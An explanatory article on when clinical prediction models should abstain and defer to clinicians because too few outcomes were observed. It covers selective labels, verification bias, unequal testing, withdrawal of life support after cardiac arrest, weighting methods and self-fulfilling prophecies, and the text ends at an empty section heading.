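# When a clinical prediction algorithm should defer to a human because too few outcomes were observed

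## Observed outcomes, missing outcomes and deferral

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer a later event, such as death within 30 days. Developers build these models from past patients with recorded outcomes. Some kinds of patients have few or no recorded outcomes because the condition is rare, nobody ordered the test, or doctors withdrew treatment before it was clear whether the patient would recover. The model can still produce an estimate for such a patient, or it can defer, which means giving no prediction and passing the decision to a clinician. Deferral has drawbacks too, since the clinician may be relying on the same limited experience. Whether the model should predict or defer depends largely on why the outcomes are missing.

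A clinical prediction model is fitted to a table with one row per past patient. Each row holds the patient's features (age, blood results, findings on examination) and a label, which is the outcome of interest coded as yes or no. A fitting procedure, whether for logistic regression or a neural network, then searches for the formula that best maps features to labels. For example, Chappell and colleagues' rule predicts the two-year risk of a foot ulcer in people with diabetes from three yes-or-no features: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) reuse this rule as a test case in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*. The log-odds of an ulcer are −3.81, plus 1.11 for lost feeling, 0.70 for a missing pulse and 1.95 for a previous ulcer or amputation. The risk is therefore about 2% for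 a patient with none of these features and about 49% for a patient with all three.

A patient is an observed case if their recorded outcome can serve as a label, and an unobserved case if nobody recorded their outcome. A fitted prediction formula returns a risk for any set of features, including sets that hardly any observed case had. It is extrapolating when it predicts for a kind of patient who is rare or absent among the observed cases, but an ordinary risk score does not show this.

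### What can happen to a new case

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued that medical models should be able to abstain, meaning to give no prediction for a case. They noted that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no such option. Abstention alone does not determine who decides next. A system defers when it also passes the case to a human, for example by paging the senior cardiologist. A second opinion is a further independent human judgement, which a clinician may want after a deferral or after a prediction that looks wrong.

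Kompa and colleagues describe two standard ways to let a model abstain. One assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct prediction, 1 to a wrong one, and α, between 0 and 1, to an abstention. If the predicted risk p is accurate, the more likely answer is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so abstaining has the lower expected penalty whenever that probability exceeds α. At α = 0.2, the model abstains for every risk between 20% and 80%. Using a single α assumes that handing over carries the same penalty for every patient, which is doubtful if clinicians handle some kinds of patient much better than others.

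The other way adds a selection function g(x), computed from the patient's features x, and the model predicts only where g(x) reaches a threshold h. Raising h lowers coverage, the share of cases for which the algorithm gives a prediction. Developers can plot error against coverage before any clinical evaluation and then settle on a point of the curve together with clinicians, as Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend. (The word has another meaning in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels. There, coverage is how often the set contains the true label.)

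How much an error in a predicted risk matters depends on how close the prediction is to the action threshold, the predicted risk at which the clinical decision changes. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 5% or more. The fitted equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the range of risks consistent with the data gives 4.7%. This difference reverses his decision, but it would not change the decision for a man with the same threshold and a predicted risk of 30%.

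### Chance and lack of data

When a predicted risk of 30% is correct, about 30 of 100 such patients will have the event, but nobody can say which 30. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, or irreducible. Epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty is doubt about the 30% itself, because the estimate is based on too few similar patients.

Riley and colleagues separated chance in the outcome from uncertainty due to limited data by comparing two models for death within 30 days of a heart attack. Both used the same method and the same source of patients, but one was built on 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 died, and the other on a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. The death rate was 7% in both, so chance in the outcome was about the same. The researchers then refitted each model on 10,000 random resamples of its own data (bootstrapping) to see how much the estimates for individual patients varied.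 For one patient, the small model's estimate was 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to give a doctor much guidance.

Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to defer because too few outcomes were observed. When a predicted risk of 50% is based on thousands of similar patients, the patient's outcome is hard to predict, but the estimate is reliable and the clinician should see it. More records would not make the outcome easier to predict. Part 3 of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2026) suggests looking for more informative predictors in such a case, or asking whether the model is worth building. The penalty-based rule for abstention does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so it abstains on the well-supported 50% but accepts a 3% that may be based on no similar patients. Bakumenko and colleagues therefore treat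 epistemic uncertainty as the signal to abstain and aleatoric uncertainty as something to communicate.

However, a bootstrap interval cannot account for kinds of patients missing from the training set, because it only shows how an estimate varies across resamples of the patients in that set. Riley and colleagues warn that both the estimated risk and its interval may be unreliable if the data do not represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

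### A thousand patients who look alike

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 past patients with the same age band, complaint and routine blood results. Clinicians tested 400 of them for a disease, and 40 tested positive. The other 600 have no result. A new patient arrives with the same record, and the doctor wants to know the patient's risk of having the disease.

The observation probability is the chance that the outcome is observed for a patient with these features. Here it is 400 in 1,000, or 40%. Among the tested patients, 10% had the disease, but the data don't show how many of the 600 untested patients had it. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data is Missing*, by Garg, Balachandar and Pierson, draws this situation as a grid of question marks, because without further information, anywhere from none to all of the untested patients could have the disease.

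The number of undetected cases among the 600 untested patients depends on how clinicians chose the 400 they tested. If they chose at random, the 600 should include about 60 undetected cases. If they picked patients who looked ill in ways the record omits, such as grey skin or a worried spouse's account, the 600 probably include fewer. If they tested whoever pressed for it, the 600 could include more. The table of features and results is identical in each case, so it can't be used to determine how the patients were chosen.

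Developers still have to decide how to handle the 600 patients with missing outcomes. If they drop them, the model estimates the new patient's risk at 10%. If they count them as negative, the estimate is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. With an action threshold of 5%, the same data would lead to opposite decisions.

### Too few events

There can be too few outcomes simply because there are few patients. For the foot-ulcer rule, Riley and colleagues started from the usual minimum sample, 453 people, which is enough to estimate the overall risk and keep overfitting small. About 2% of the population has all three warning signs, so the sample would include nine or ten such patients. The expected 95% interval around their 49% risk is 28% to 70%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points or less for every patient would require a sample of 9,126 people.

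The need for those 9,126 people depends on the action threshold. Chappell and colleagues suggested preventive treatment at risks of about 6% or more. An interval of 28% to 70% lies wholly above that threshold, so the advice to treat is safe even though the risk estimate is imprecise. If the treatment were expensive or had side effects, and doctors reserved it for risks above 20%, the uncertainty would instead affect decisions for patients with an estimated risk of 13%. Riley and colleagues calculate that a reasonable target sample size would then be about 1,224 people. A rule to defer whenever the interval is wide would refer many patients to a human when the treatment decision is not in doubt.

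Small groups inside a larger dataset have the same problem. In a planned model of acute kidney injury in intensive care that included ethnicity as a feature, the expected interval with 795 patients was on average 35 points wide for Asian patients, who were about 2% of the cohort, and 13 points wide for White patients. The problem was smaller with the full 20,413 patients, 508 of them Asian. When ethnicity was left out of the model, the widths were similar for the two groups (17 points each with 511 patients). But such a model assumes that patients with the same measurements have the same risk whatever their ethnicity. If they don't, the interval is narrow around the wrong risk.

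This shortage is a practical problem that can be solved by collecting more data of the same kind, although this may take a very long time for a disease with a few dozen cases a year.

### Tests for some patients only

The 600 patients without a result are an example of what machine-learning researchers call selective labels, where a past human decision determines whose outcome is observed. Diagnostic researchers have long known a closely related problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces the two lines of work to papers from 1978 and 1983. It adds its own case, in which heart models that did well on tested patients did worse than chance on untested ones.

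Verification bias arises when patients who test positive in a study of a diagnostic test are more likely than the others to receive the definitive examination. Its other names include referral bias and work-up bias (*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, 2023). In a worked example from *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008), 500 people are screened for cancer by imaging. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied people only, imaging detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and gives normal results for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

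Suppose instead that the people without a biopsy resemble the biopsied people with the same image result. Then about 67 of the 100 abnormal images and 50 of the 400 normal ones belong to people with cancer. Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%, so the test now appears to miss many cancers and raise few false alarms, nearly the reverse of the uncorrected result. The correction is fragile because it scales up just five cancers found by biopsy to 50. The corrected sensitivity would be 63% if the biopsies had found four and 53% if they had found six.

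Real studies often have this structure. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) describes PIOPED, a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had angiography, the definitive examination. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011) reports that an older review found verification bias in 54% of 112 diagnostic studies in major journals.

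Collecting more records under the same testing habits does not help. With ten times as many patients, 4,000 would be tested, 400 of them positive, and 6,000 would still have unknown outcomes. The 95% interval for the positive rate among tested patients would narrow from roughly 7–13% to 9–11%, so the model would look more trustworthy even though the unknown share stayed at 60%. Results for some of the people whom clinicians now leave untested would help.

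Statistical corrections can sometimes do part of that work, for instance by giving extra weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, point out that such corrections typically rest on two assumptions, both of which they regard as often unrealistic. Every kind of patient must have a real chance of an observed outcome, which statisticians call overlap or positivity, and no unrecorded factor may affect whose outcome is observed. The 1,000 patients satisfy overlap as far as the record shows, since 40% of them had the test. Patients too frail for the procedure would violate it if none of them were ever tested, because there would be nobody to give extra weight to. The 40% is also an average, so the group may include patients who, for some unrecorded reason, had no chance of being tested.

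### Unequal testing between groups

Testing habits can also differ between groups of patients. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied the effects of labeling untested patients negative, which is common practice. For example, many sepsis models take their labels from definitions based on laboratory tests, so untested patients are automatically labeled negative. Developers defend this practice by arguing that a model trained only on tested patients may be valid only for the small fraction of patients who get tested.

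Disparate censorship is their term for any difference in testing rates between groups. Undertesting means that one group is less likely to be tested than another at the same level of risk. Neither implies the other, because a lower-risk group may properly get fewer tests, and equal overall rates can hide the undertesting of a sicker group.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each have a true risk of 10%, and chance alone decides who is tested. Clinicians test 400 people in one group and find 40 cases, then test 200 in the other and find 20. If untested people are labelled negative, the apparent risks are 4% and 2%. A model trained on these labels that uses group membership, or a proxy for it, will rate the less-tested group at half the risk of the other. If clinicians act on that rating, they will test that group even less, and the next round of labels will be worse.

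Chang and colleagues proved that unequal testing does not always harm one group's predictions more than the other's. They measured how well a model ranks patients using the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the disease ranks above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing. When the groups have the same mix of features and the same link from features to disease, no gap in ranking appears, however unequal the testing. When one group has more high-risk patients, ranking is preserved if the lower-risk group is the undertested one. In their simulation, the AUROC gap then stayed at 0.01 or below, whereas undertesting the higher-risk group widened the gap steadily as clinicians missed more cases. When the same features carry different risks in different groups, as heart attack symptoms can in women and men, the guarantee requires clinicians' testing criteria to run parallel to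 the true boundary between sick and well within each group. All these proofs assume that the features perfectly separate sick patients from well ones, which is not true of real records.

Ranking the groups equally also offers limited reassurance, because the threshold for action is a level of risk, not a rank. Without group membership as an input, the model in the two-group example predicts a 3% risk for everybody. This removes the gap between the groups, but the prediction is less than a third of each patient's true risk.

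Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of hospital stays at one Boston medical centre. Black patients were significantly less likely to have blood counts, basic metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gas tests and a common blood test for heart failure. Because the comparison used raw rates, it shows unequal testing but, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, does not prove undertesting, which would require knowing how ill the untested patients were.

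### Outcomes that treatment decisions cut off

Each of the 600 untested patients either had the disease or did not, and a test at the time would have shown which. After a cardiac arrest, the missing outcome can be impossible to learn. Many patients reach intensive care in a coma and can take days to wake. When doctors see no chance of awakening, most families choose withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST). The patient then dies, and nobody can learn whether they would have woken.

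Schoeffer and colleagues studied 2,676 patients from one American academic hospital, and WLST had made recovery unknowable for 1,650 of them (61.7%). Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, count 1,429 such patients among 2,497, but their count also includes patients whose organs failed or whose hearts stopped again before anyone could assess recovery.

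These cases are easy to mishandle because the record shows a death, so the outcome does not appear to be missing. Biomedical researchers commonly assume that the decision to withdraw treatment was correct and code the patient as one who would not have recovered. According to Shen and colleagues, a model trained on such labels largely learns when physicians used to limit treatment. If the model then gives a similar patient a poor prognosis and the family agrees to withdrawal because of it, the resulting death makes the prediction look correct.

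Schoeffer and colleagues introduced the term label indeterminacy for cases where some outcomes cannot be known and there is no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in. Each method rests on assumptions that nobody can check or that are known to be false. A panel of experts can only estimate what would have happened. Shen and colleagues see the same problem in traumatic brain injury and in decisions about starting dialysis.

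More records would not fix this shortage, because the number of patients whose recovery can't be known would grow in proportion. Nor can a hospital test these patients later, as it might for some of the 600. Outcomes for comparable patients whose treatment continued would help with future prognoses. But doctors and families mostly continued treatment when the outlook seemed better, and a hospital cannot keep a patient on life support against the family's wishes in order to complete a dataset.

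## What goes wrong when a model extrapolates

When a hospital cannot obtain the missing outcomes, developers can still train a model on the observed cases and use it for all patients. They then assume that features and outcomes are related in the same way among patients whose outcomes nobody recorded. This assumption can fail badly even when the model is exactly right about every kind of observed case, as Schubert and colleagues show in a short derivation.

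### How testing decisions distort the risk

Suppose a model's only input is a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that shows some heart disease but not all of it. Clinicians choosing whom to send for a definitive test also know other things, such as what the pain feels like and what the blood tests found. They therefore find a good deal of disease that the ECG does not show, in people they had some other reason to test.

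Take a group of patients with identical ECGs, and let π be the share who have disease hidden from the ECG. Let a be the chance that clinicians test a patient with hidden disease, and b the chance that they test a patient without it. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of hidden disease on each side of the testing decision:

- among tested patients, π/(1 − π) × a/b
- among untested patients, π/(1 − π) × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

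If hidden disease affects 50 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians test 80% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, they will test 40 patients with hidden disease and 95 without it. Hidden disease therefore affects 40 of the 135 tested patients, or about 30%, and 10 of the 865 untested patients, or about 1.2%.

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn a risk of 30% for this ECG, but that estimate is about 25 times too high for the untested patients. A narrow interval around the 30% would not reveal this error.

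The model overestimates risk more for some ECGs than for others, because clinicians rely on other evidence mainly when the ECG looks harmless. It can therefore rank patients in the wrong order, which wouldn't happen if it overestimated everyone's risk by the same factor. Suppose the 1,000 patients above have normal-looking ECGs, and another 2% of them have disease that the ECG can reveal. In a second group of 1,000 patients, all with abnormal ECGs, hidden disease again affects 5%, visible disease affects 20%, and clinicians test 90% regardless of their other findings.

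| ECG | Tested patients | Diseased, among tested | Untested patients | Diseased, among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking | 135 | 42 (31%) | 865 | 28 (3.2%) |
| Abnormal | 900 | 225 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

Among tested patients, those with a normal-looking ECG have a higher risk than those with an abnormal one, and the model learns this ranking. Among newly arrived patients, before anyone has decided whom to test, the risk is 7% with a normal-looking ECG and 25% with an abnormal one. The model would predict 31% and 25%. If the hospital could investigate only one of two such patients and followed the model, it would choose the one with the normal-looking ECG, whose risk is actually lower.

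Schubert and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 70% of diseased patients had hidden disease. They calculated the ideal risk for tested patients directly from the simulation's known probabilities, so poor model fitting could not explain the results. They then varied how much testing depended on clinical findings that the model did not receive. When clinicians tested at random, the scores ranked untested patients reasonably well. As testing became more targeted, the AUROC rose slightly, then fell steeply to 0.38, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With fully targeted testing, the ranking fell below chance once hidden disease made up roughly 35–40% of all cases. The ranking reversed only when targeted testing and hidden disease were both present.

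### The electrocardiogram study

The same researchers looked for this reversal in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. The syndrome includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the muscle is short of blood but troponin, the blood test for muscle damage, stays negative and the ECG can be normal. A firm diagnosis requires catheterisation, an invasive procedure that images the coronary arteries, and most patients with chest pain never have it.

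The data came from the emergency department of an urban academic hospital. Clinicians catheterised the patient within ten days of 2,437 visits, and ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test after 65,854 others. Schubert and colleagues took three existing ECG models, ST-MEM, ECGFounder and ECGFlow, and trained them further on the catheterised group to predict whether the patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. About a third of the catheterised visits led to one of these procedures. The models reached AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 on catheterised patients.

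The untested patients had no such label, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days. These events followed 12.7% of the untested visits. The three models had AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478, where 0.5 is chance, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. All three models also predicted 30-day deaths worse than chance. For events with a positive troponin test, two models were below chance and the third, ST-MEM, was close to chance at 0.497.

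A second experiment varied the diagnosis that the models learned to predict. The researchers trained a separate model for each diagnosis, using ECGs from patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography, the imaging part of catheterisation. They then applied the models unchanged to the emergency department patients. The table gives the AUROCs for those patients.

| Diagnosis used for training | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | 30-day events, catheterised patients | 30-day events, untested patients |
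|---|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation, a typical ECG sign | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

All three heart attack models transferred to the untested patients, so extrapolation does not always fail. For the blocked-artery model, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest-scoring tenth of untested patients to 30.5% in the highest-scoring tenth. For the unstable angina model, it fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome, whose positive training labels were about 70% unstable angina, had partly learned both patterns. Its event rates were high at both ends of the scale, so it could barely rank patients.

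A developer who had outcomes only for catheterised patients could not have foreseen this. The model for any acute coronary syndrome was the best of the five when judged on stents and bypasses, but it was nearly useless for untested patients. The blocked-artery model looked weaker by that measure but was a much better choice for untested patients.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the headline contrast, 0.740–0.770 against 0.381–0.478, changes the outcome as well as the patients. Schubert and colleagues say that 30-day events are an imperfect substitute for missed disease, because a missed case may not lead to an event and an event may have another cause. When the outcome is held fixed in the Chongqing experiment, the unstable angina model scores 0.402 among catheterised patients, so it was already ranking patients backwards before anyone applied it to untested ones. Its training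 labels may be part of the explanation. Heart attacks counted as negatives, which would train the model to give low scores to ECGs that look like a heart attack, and patients with such ECGs are likely to have more events.

That explanation does not directly apply to the three models trained on stents and bypasses, which also ranked untested patients backwards. The real data show a reversal, but they do not prove that hidden disease and targeted testing caused all of it. It is also hard to predict which diagnoses will transfer. When the researchers set up the experiment, they listed heart attacks without ST elevation among the diagnoses that an ECG may not show, yet the model for those heart attacks did nearly as well as the other two heart attack models.

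They advise training the model on disease that its input can reveal, and evaluating it on patients outside the testing pathway whenever an independent outcome is available. They suspect a similar problem in mammography, where some invasive lobular cancers do not show on the image and doctors find them by other means.

### Weighting the observed cases

The standard statistical remedy is inverse probability weighting. Developers use the recorded features to estimate the probability that each patient's outcome is observed, then weight each observed case by one divided by that probability when they fit the prediction model. A patient with a 40% chance of a test counts as 2.5 patients, and one with a 5% chance counts as 20, so tested patients also represent similar patients who went untested. A variant weights each observed case by the chance of no test divided by the chance of a test, which makes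 the observed cases resemble the untested group instead of the whole population.

Weighting changes how much each kind of patient counts, but it cannot change the outcome rate within each kind. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical records, all 400 tested patients get the same weight of 2.5. The 40 positives become 100 out of 1,000, so the estimated risk is still 10%. Likewise, weights based on the ECG alone do not change the 31% figure for a normal-looking ECG.

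Schubert and colleagues confirmed this in a version of their simulation with fitted models. The AUROC among untested patients was 0.378 both without weights and with weights estimated from the model's input. It rose to 0.638 when they instead used the true testing probabilities, which also depended on the clinical sign missing from the model's input.

A simplified version of the hidden disease example shows why this works. Suppose every patient with hidden disease has a symptom that nobody else has. Clinicians test 80% of patients with the symptom and 10% of patients without it. Each of the 40 tested patients with the symptom gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each of the 95 tested patients without it gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The weighted counts are 10 and 855, which equal the numbers of untested patients with and without the symptom. But the developers can only do this if somebody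 recorded the symptom, and hospital records often omit what prompted a test.

Training on visible disease alone, without weights, also gave an AUROC of 0.638 in the simulation. That approach needs labels that separate visible from hidden disease, and its probabilities were less accurate because they left out hidden disease. The researchers tried weighting only in simulation, so how much it would have helped with the real ECGs is unknown.

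After cardiac arrest, the conditions for weighting fail for a different reason. Schoeffer and colleagues found that some comatose patients had such clear signs of a poor outlook that they had little or no chance of continued treatment. If doctors continue treatment for only one in 100 patients of some kind, weighting uses that patient's outcome to represent the other 99. Decisions to withdraw treatment also depended on what families told the doctors and on medical details missing from the dataset. Developers can check the records for kinds of patients with no observed outcomes, but they cannot use those records to rule out the influence of unrecorded factors. Extrapolation always requires some assumption about the unobserved cases, but some assumptions are easier to defend than the ones weighting needs here.

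### Ten models for the same patients

Schoeffer and colleagues then asked how much the choice of method matters. They built ten models to predict whether a comatose patient would recover, meaning regain consciousness and leave hospital alive. All ten were random forests, which average many decision trees, and all used the same 1,026 patients with known outcomes. They differed only in how they handled the 1,650 patients who died after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST).

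Four models used only hospital records. Six also used estimates from the 38 specialists in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, who judged each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers tested the models on patients with known outcomes by repeatedly holding back a fifth of them, training on the rest and predicting the outcomes of those held back. They also counted how many WLST patients each model gave a 1% chance of recovery or less, a threshold doctors often use when deciding whether to continue treatment.

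| What the model did with WLST patients | AUROC, known outcomes | WLST patients at or below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Left them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Left them out and weighted the others | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Counted all of them as non-recovery | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar observed case | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Used three expert estimates separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Used the average estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
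| Used the most optimistic estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Used estimates only if all three fell on the same side of 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Used estimates only if all three were 1% or lower | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| Did the same, with weighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The models were practically indistinguishable on patients with known outcomes, but the share of WLST patients given a 1% or lower chance of recovery ranged from 0.6% to 52%, depending on the model. For 323 patients (19.6%), at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. A family could hear that there was essentially no hope or that there was a real chance, depending on a technical choice that nobody at the bedside would know about.

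The similar AUROCs are not very surprising, since all ten models learned from the same observed cases. This also makes the test weak, because it cannot evaluate the models outside the range of those cases, where their assumptions differ.

The 19.6% figure depends on which methods are compared, because it counts a patient if any two of the ten disagree. Copying the outcome of the most similar patient produced many of the sharpest disagreements, and one could reasonably exclude that method because some WLST patients had no similar observed case. But even two very common methods disagree. For 111 WLST patients, about 7% of the group, counting WLST as non-recovery gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less, while leaving WLST patients out of the training data gave more than 10%.

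When a model's predictions are too low or too high overall, developers can often correct them by shifting the probabilities to match observed outcomes, but here there are no outcomes to match. The models also ranked patients differently. Of the WLST patients, 74 were in the bottom third under one model and the top third under another. One patient's predicted chance of recovery was above 70% in the model that used the most optimistic expert and below 5% in the model that copied the most similar case. For another patient, the reverse was true.

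Models trained in different ways will always disagree somewhat, but the ten models disagreed more about WLST patients than about patients with known outcomes, which suggests that the missing labels are a cause. The experiment cannot show which model was right for any of the 1,650 patients. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such systems should predict something whose true value can be known, such as how experts judged similar cases.

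*Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) compared models using data on 1,254 comatose patients, 29% of whom woke, at two medical centres. One model treated a patient's later chance of waking as unknown from the moment life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn. Another took the most common shortcut and counted every patient who died after withdrawal as a true failure to wake. This second model was systematically more pessimistic about the patients most likely to have treatment withdrawn.

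This does not establish that the model that predicted better outcomes was correct. Ending follow-up at withdrawal assumes these patients would have woken at the same rate as similar-looking patients who stayed on treatment. If doctors withdrew treatment from patients who were sicker in ways that were not recorded, that rate is too high. The model ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.93 at one centre and 0.83 at the other, but those scores were based only on observed outcomes.

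### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions can influence patients' outcomes. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that makes the predicted outcome more likely. A poor prognosis can do this when it leads to withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* discusses the consequences for research, since doctors cannot learn from errors that stay hidden.

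Machine-learning researchers study the wider phenomenon as performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is later applied to. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for algorithms that produce models that work well on the data resulting from their own use. Pursuing that goal alone is dangerous in medicine, because a model can meet it when its predictions of poor outcomes lead to those outcomes.

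Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when using an accurate model can harm patients. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longer. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

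Suppose, for example, that there are 100 patients of each kind and that, with everyone treated, 70 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive six months. The model's AUROC is then 0.65. After the change, 70 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast tumours do. The AUROC rises to 0.75 because survivors and non-survivors are now easier to tell apart. Twenty more patients have died, but if the centre monitored only the AUROC, it would report an improvement.

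A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a helpful model because its accuracy has declined. Suppose a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, none of whom were treated before, and doctors now give them a drug that works. Fewer of them have heart attacks, so their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUROC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a rise in AUROC can mean harm or benefit, depending on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one and on whether they now treat patients with a good or a bad outlook.

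The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, past doctors treated all patients alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. Intensive care after cardiac arrest is different because doctors have always withdrawn treatment from only some patients. The results therefore prove that a model can be accurate after deployment and still cause harm, but they do not show how often harmful models occur in practice.

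In the radiotherapy example, a check of calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, would at first reveal the change, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But the monitoring team might conclude that the model had become too optimistic and retrain it on the new data. The updated model would predict 20%, which would match the observed rate and support continuing to withhold radiotherapy. More generally, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where treatment makes no difference.

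That result offers little reassurance after cardiac arrest, because their definition counts a model as harmful only if outcomes are worse than under previous practice. Suppose that 10 of 100 similar patients would wake if treatment continued, but doctors have always withdrawn it. The records show no recoveries, so a model that counts these deaths as non-recovery predicts a zero chance of recovery. Doctors keep withdrawing treatment, and no one recovers. The predictions match the outcomes perfectly before and after deployment. The model is not harmful by this definition, but its apparent accuracy seems to confirm the doctors' mistaken belief that none of these patients could recover.

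*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* points out that medical progress can cause the same problem even when past decisions were correct at the time. If a new treatment would let some of these patients wake, a model trained on older records would still advise against continuing. Doctors who followed that advice would never observe the outcomes a later model would need to learn otherwise.

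Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend judging a model by what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, as long as caregivers without the model kept treating everyone. It would not reveal the mistake about the 100 comatose patients, because doctors in both arms would withdraw treatment from all of them and outcomes would not differ.

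## Finding the cases that observed outcomes do not cover

A hospital has to identify the patients whose risk it cannot estimate reliably from its records when they arrive, before it knows their outcomes. It can use only the new patient's features and its records of past patients. With these, developers can count similar patients whose outcomes were observed, estimate how often such patients have their outcome observed, refit the model to see whether its prediction changes, or use the model's own confidence.

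### Counting similar observed cases

The simplest signal is the number of observed cases that resemble the new patient, together with how many of them had the outcome. This is easiest to misread when none of them did. Suppose doctors continued treatment for 30 comatose patients with similar findings, and none recovered. The observed recovery rate is 0%, but a true chance of several percent could easily produce the same result. If each patient's chance of recovery is p, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that none of the 30 recovers is (1 − p)^30. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For n patients it is

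1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Similar patients, none with the outcome | Upper limit for the risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A hospital relying on counting alone would need 299 similar patients, all of whom stayed on treatment and did not recover, to show that a patient's chance of recovery is below doctors' usual 1% threshold. The cardiac arrest dataset that Schoeffer and colleagues used had only 1,026 patients of every kind with known outcomes. If the threshold were 5%, 59 similar patients with no recoveries would be enough. In a group of only 30, a single recovery raises the upper limit on the chance of recovery from 9.5% to about 15%.

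The calculation is exact, but someone has to decide which patients count as similar. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, so with many features, few patients match exactly. Developers then have to ignore some features, group values into bands, or define a distance between patients and count everyone within it. Suppose 300 patients had the same neurological findings, 270 of them over 70 and 30 under 50, and none recovered. For a new patient aged 45, the upper limit on the chance of recovery is just under 1% if age does not matter and 9.5% if only the younger patients are comparable. The 30 younger patients are too few to show whether age matters, so the choice depends on medical knowledge.

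A regression model involves the same kind of choice, but less visibly. The foot-ulcer rule, for example, assumes that a missing pulse adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the patient's other signs. This lets it use information from all patients to predict for a rare combination of signs. If the assumption holds, deferring whenever a patient has few close matches will send some patients to a human even though their predictions are sound.

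Counting similar observed cases also does not detect selection. In the example of 1,000 patients with identical records, the new patient has plenty of similar observed cases (400), but those cases don't show how clinicians chose them from the 1,000.

### Estimating the observation probability

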